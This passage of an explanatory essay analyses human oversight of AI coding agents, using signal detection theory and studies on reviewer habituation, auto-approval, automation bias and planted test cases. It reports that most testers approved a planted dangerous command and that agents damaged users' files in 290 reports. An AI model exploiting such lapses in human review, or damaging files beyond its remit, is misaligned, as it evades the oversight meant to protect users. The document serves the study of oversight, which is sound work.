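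By then the answer would probably have changed, as it did for the planner whose software was updated. Someone who compared the teams in mid-2025 would have correctly concluded that professionals should overrule the bots, but that conclusion was out of date by the following spring.

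## Reviewers who approve or reject the work of AI agents

The planner can check her sales forecasts against sales, but she rarely learns whether she was right to approve an agent's command. Her employer therefore needs another way to find out how a year of approvals has affected her judgement. The share of commands she approves isn't enough, because approving 97% could be sensible or careless depending on how often the agent makes mistakes.

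### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, splits a reviewer's performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well she tells faulty commands from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she blocks a command. To measure them, someone has to know which commands were faulty. Her hit rate is the share of faulty commands she blocks, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound commands she blocks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formulas:

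*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. A sensitivity (*d′*) of 0 means she can't tell the two kinds of command apart. A criterion (*c*) above 0 means she leans towards approving.

In the example at the start, the agent proposed 100 commands, 10 of them faulty. The table shows the planner's first month and three ways she might work a year later.

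| | Faulty commands blocked (of 10) | Sound commands blocked (of 90) | Mistakes | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 4 | 9 | 15 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Later, more suspicious | 7 | 27 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Later, more trusting | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Later, more skilled | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

In the second and third rows, only her criterion has changed. The trusting planner makes fewer mistakes than she did in her first month, but nine of her ten mistakes are faulty commands that she approved.

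Whether she is too trusting depends on what each mistake costs. The best threshold is

*β* = (sound commands / faulty commands) × (cost of blocking a sound one / cost of approving a faulty one)

and the matching criterion is the natural logarithm of *β* divided by *d′*. Suppose approving a faulty command costs nine times as much as blocking a sound one. With 10 faulty commands in 100, *β* is 1 and the best criterion is 0, so the suspicious planner has it right despite her 30 mistakes. If a better agent makes only one faulty command in 100, *β* rises to 11. A planner with a sensitivity of 1.0 should then approve almost everything, and she will catch about 3% of the faulty commands. With a sensitivity of 2.4, the best she can do is to catch about 58%. Approving nearly everything can therefore be the rational policy for someone who isn't good at spotting faults, but then she provides almost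 no protection.

Experience could change either the reviewer's sensitivity or her criterion. She might learn what a dangerous command looks like, which raises sensitivity, or learn that the agent is usually right, which raises the criterion. She might also stop reading, which lowers sensitivity. Practice won't help her detect a fault that the prompt doesn't show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, notes that overseers need access to the relevant cues as well as the ability to notice them. Approval prompts often lack those cues. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that an uninformative prompt contributed in 31 of them. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

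### Four hundred code reviewers

Programmers review each other's work before adding it to a shared project. A reviewer can approve a change, ask for corrections or just comment, and AI agents now submit changes in the same way. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes from AI agents during seven months of 2025 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews.

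The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. Since the same people appear in both halves, the rise can't come from some reviewers leaving and others joining.

The result still covers only the 400 regular reviewers, out of 2,494 in the full dataset, who wrote about two thirds of the reviews. It leaves out anyone who gave up on AI code after five bad experiences, so the average reviewer's opinion of AI code may have improved less than theirs did.

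Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise of 14.5 points, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last. They describe pooling all reviews, ordering them by each reviewer's own count (first, second, third and so on) and dividing them into tenths. If they did exactly that, the tenths contain different sets of reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote 17 reviews, so any review after a person's 17th comes from the busier half. Reviews up to the 17th make up between 47% and 59% of the total, so the last four tenths come entirely from the busier half. If busier reviewers were more lenient from the start, part of the 14.5-point rise would come from selection rather than experience.

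They may instead have divided each person's reviews into tenths separately. The averages fit this reading, since the first five tenths average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, close to the figures for the two halves. In that case, the larger figure is larger only because it compares the first tenth with the last. The 6.7-point rise is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on which method they used.

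### Trust or habit

The rise in approvals has two main explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code is good (rational trust), or repeatedly approving harmless changes may have led them to look less closely (habituation). Yu and colleagues favour habituation but say they can't rule out rational trust, because they had no measure of code quality. The code may well have improved, since the developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025.

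Approval of human code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code in the same projects rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The reviewers were therefore not simply becoming more lenient about everything. However, this comparison is between groups and doesn't follow each reviewer across both kinds of code. It also doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, since better agents would produce the same pattern.

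Yu and colleagues' main argument for habituation is that reviewers commented less over time. Reviewers averaged 1.01 comments on specific lines per review in the first tenth and 0.79 in the last, a fall of 22%. The size of the fall is uncertain because these are the same tenths as before, but comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews also showed a significant decline. People whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. The researchers reason that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as carefully.

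However, the number of comments also depends on how many problems reviewers find. Suppose reviewers never comment when they approve and write 1.4 comments on average when they don't. As approvals rise from 27.9% to 42.4%, the average would fall from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, which is nearly the whole decline. Reviewers do sometimes comment on changes they approve, so the rise in approvals alone could explain at most this much. Still, the fall in comments may add little evidence beyond the rise in approvals.

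The time to review isn't much help either, because it includes the time a change spends waiting in a queue. The median gap between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading.

People who use agents report some habituation. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. It also notes that approving an agent's actions differs from reviewing its code, because an action's effects may never appear in the code. Little is known about whether people who review code carefully are also careful when approving actions.

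Trust and habituation look the same as long as the agent makes no mistakes. To tell them apart, someone has to show reviewers a mistake and see whether they notice it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

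Anthropic had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, because it sells the automated alternative. It published the result when it made an automated check the default in Claude Code, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been more willing to approve commands because they had no real files to lose. Still, 86% is a large share of people to approve a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

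The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic did not report how testers with long sessions differed from the rest. Suppose 17% of testers read every prompt and always catch the command, while the others never catch it. If the careful testers work so slowly that few of them get past 50 prompts, they might make up only 5% of the testers who do. The catch rate would then fall from 17% to 5% even though nobody had become less careful. Giving every tester the same number of prompts and placing the dangerous one at random would rule this out.

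The experiment also measured only how often testers rejected dangerous commands, not how often they rejected sound ones. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected 3% of the sound commands throughout, their sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.2, so by the end they could barely tell a dangerous command from a sound one. If their sensitivity stayed at 0.9 and only their criterion changed, they were rejecting only 0.5% of sound commands by the end. Habituation seems the likelier explanation for such obvious commands, but Anthropic would need the testers' rejection rate for sound commands to show it.

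Claude Code users approve 97% of commands and reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and are easier to understand, and a user may reject one because she prefers a different approach. But the contrast suggests that people who approve nearly all commands can still disagree with the agent.

The experiment shows what repetition may do within a single session, but it can't show whether testers would have been attentive again the next morning or whether a year of such sessions would have a lasting effect.

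### Users who stop approving each action

Many users switch off approval requests before they can become habituated to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

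That may be right, but the curves don't follow the same people over time. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five or more a day for up to five months. Such users are unusual and may have worked differently from the beginning.

Selection alone could produce the whole increase in auto-approval. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve and the other 80% never do. The first group will probably use the agent more, because it doesn't keep stopping to ask them for approval. If they are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the people who do, even though nobody has changed their habits. The currency trader data have the same problem. Anthropic could check for this by following individual users from their first session.

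The company offers other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may not yet have found the setting that changes this. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. Other users wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Only some of the interruptions that supplied context or corrected the agent resemble an overseer catching a mistake. A user who is asked to approve each step can refuse a bad command at the prompt, while one who auto-approves has to interrupt to stop it, so interruptions should rise with auto-approval even if users are no more watchful.

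Watching an agent prevents damage only if the user notices the problem in time. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of damaged files, and in 80 of those 105 the user had auto-approved the action. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. We can't tell from these reports how often auto-approval causes damage, because nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong.

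### Knowing the subject

Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than repetition. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner, and an accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert.

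Users rated as novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, while those rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. If that holds for the garden-furniture planner, a basic database course would help her with the agent's commands more than further study of furniture.

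These figures measure success, not bias, and the expertise ratings may be partly circular. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that goes well probably makes its user look more expert.

Evidence on bias itself comes from smaller studies of experts who receive advice from AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), experts abandoned a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. The researchers scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in professional experience (under five years, five to ten, ten to fifteen, over fifteen). A ten-second countdown raised it by the same amount, from 0.48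 to 0.54, so time pressure could cancel the benefit of several more years in the profession.

The veterans relied less on the AI, but they may have ignored some good advice along with the bad, since the AI made the pathologists' estimates more accurate on average. In signal detection terms, the study shows that their criterion was different, but not that they were better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

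Experience with AI tools may matter less than professional training. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. On the difficult conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the AI's predictions and 50% of the time with them. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 9 points among those who had. It fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time, and by 10 points among physicians.

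The three-point advantage for AI experience is small, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. Clinicians with AI experience were also older and more likely to be physicians. If, for example, 30% of the clinicians without AI experience had the shorter training, compared with 10% of those with it, the difference in training alone would produce a gap of 1.6 points, about half the observed gap.

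Military training may also reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

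The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for practice scores, but the cadets had chosen a military career and passed a demanding selection process, so they may have differed from the public before their training. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

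A second comparison does little to separate sensitivity from criterion. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of trials), but the number of trials suggests that they counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Cadets changed their answers less often in general (in 14% of trials, against 23% for the other group), so they may have been more stubborn rather than better at recognising bad advice.

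None of these studies followed anyone as they gained experience. Their findings are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which found complacency in experts and novices alike. Even the experts in these studies followed some bad advice, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that experts over-rely on AI especially when a task lies slightly outside their field. They argue that overseeing agents may erode the skills it requires, because people who delegate a task get less practice at it. If so, the planner would benefit from sometimes working with databases herself to learn about them, as well as watching the agent.

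### Remedies for declining scrutiny

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support reviewers, but most are proposals based on related research, and few people have tested them on overseers of AI agents. Remedies tested on people checking AI output have had mixed results.

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues did this for about half of their clinicians, who saw a message that the model was leaving the decision to them. Accuracy recovered only from 50% to 55%. The clinicians gave unnecessary treatments 41% of the time, about as often as without AI (40%) and less often than when they saw the wrong predictions (55%). But they failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. They seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the students in Skitka's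 flight simulator missed events that their aid did not announce. Clinicians with AI experience recovered fully, although the same doubts apply about who these clinicians were. A real system would do worse, because it would not have the known diagnoses that the researchers used to decide what to hide.

Another remedy is to show reviewers the case against the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. With a model that is right 75% of the time, a two-point loss in accuracy on its correct answers cancels a six-point gain on its wrong ones, so a remedy like this must do very little harm on the correct answers. In a second study, researching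 the model's answers online made people more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had beaten both the AI and people working alone. The participants may have succeeded just by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

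Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't become their starting point. The pathologists and cadets did this, yet some still abandoned correct answers. On average, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 in their final estimates and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. Neither study included a group that skipped the first step, so recording a view may still have helped. The planner can't predict each command, but before the agent starts she could list the files the task should touch, then look closely at any command that touches others.

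Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too much of the agents' work, and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. Mitchell and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks and shifts. If repetition caused the fall in performance during Anthropic's sessions, a break every 50 prompts might keep reviewers near their early level. But testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rotation alone wouldn't be enough. Rotation would also give each reviewer less time to learn how a particular agent fails.

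Cutting the number of prompts may help more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving approval for actions that need human judgement and letting people review related actions together. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. If the planner saw only the few commands a week that delete or overwrite something, faulty commands would make up a larger share of what she reviewed, and she would have more time for each one.

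Planted test cases, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, give reviewers more corrections and raise the share of commands that are faulty. The reviewer with 100 actions a week sees about 199 harmless actions for each harmful one. Two planted cases a week reduce this to about 40, so the best threshold for blocking falls by a factor of five. Looking harder then becomes worthwhile for her, provided that missing a planted case has consequences for her.

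Planted cases also let an employer calculate sensitivity and criterion, but slowly. A reviewer who gets two a week sees about 52 in each half of the year. If she catches half of them, the change from one half-year to the next has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so only a large change would stand out. For a team of 20 reviewers, the standard error is about 2 points. An employer can therefore find out within a year whether the team is becoming less careful, but usually not whether a particular reviewer is.

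Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases instead of the dangerous ones.
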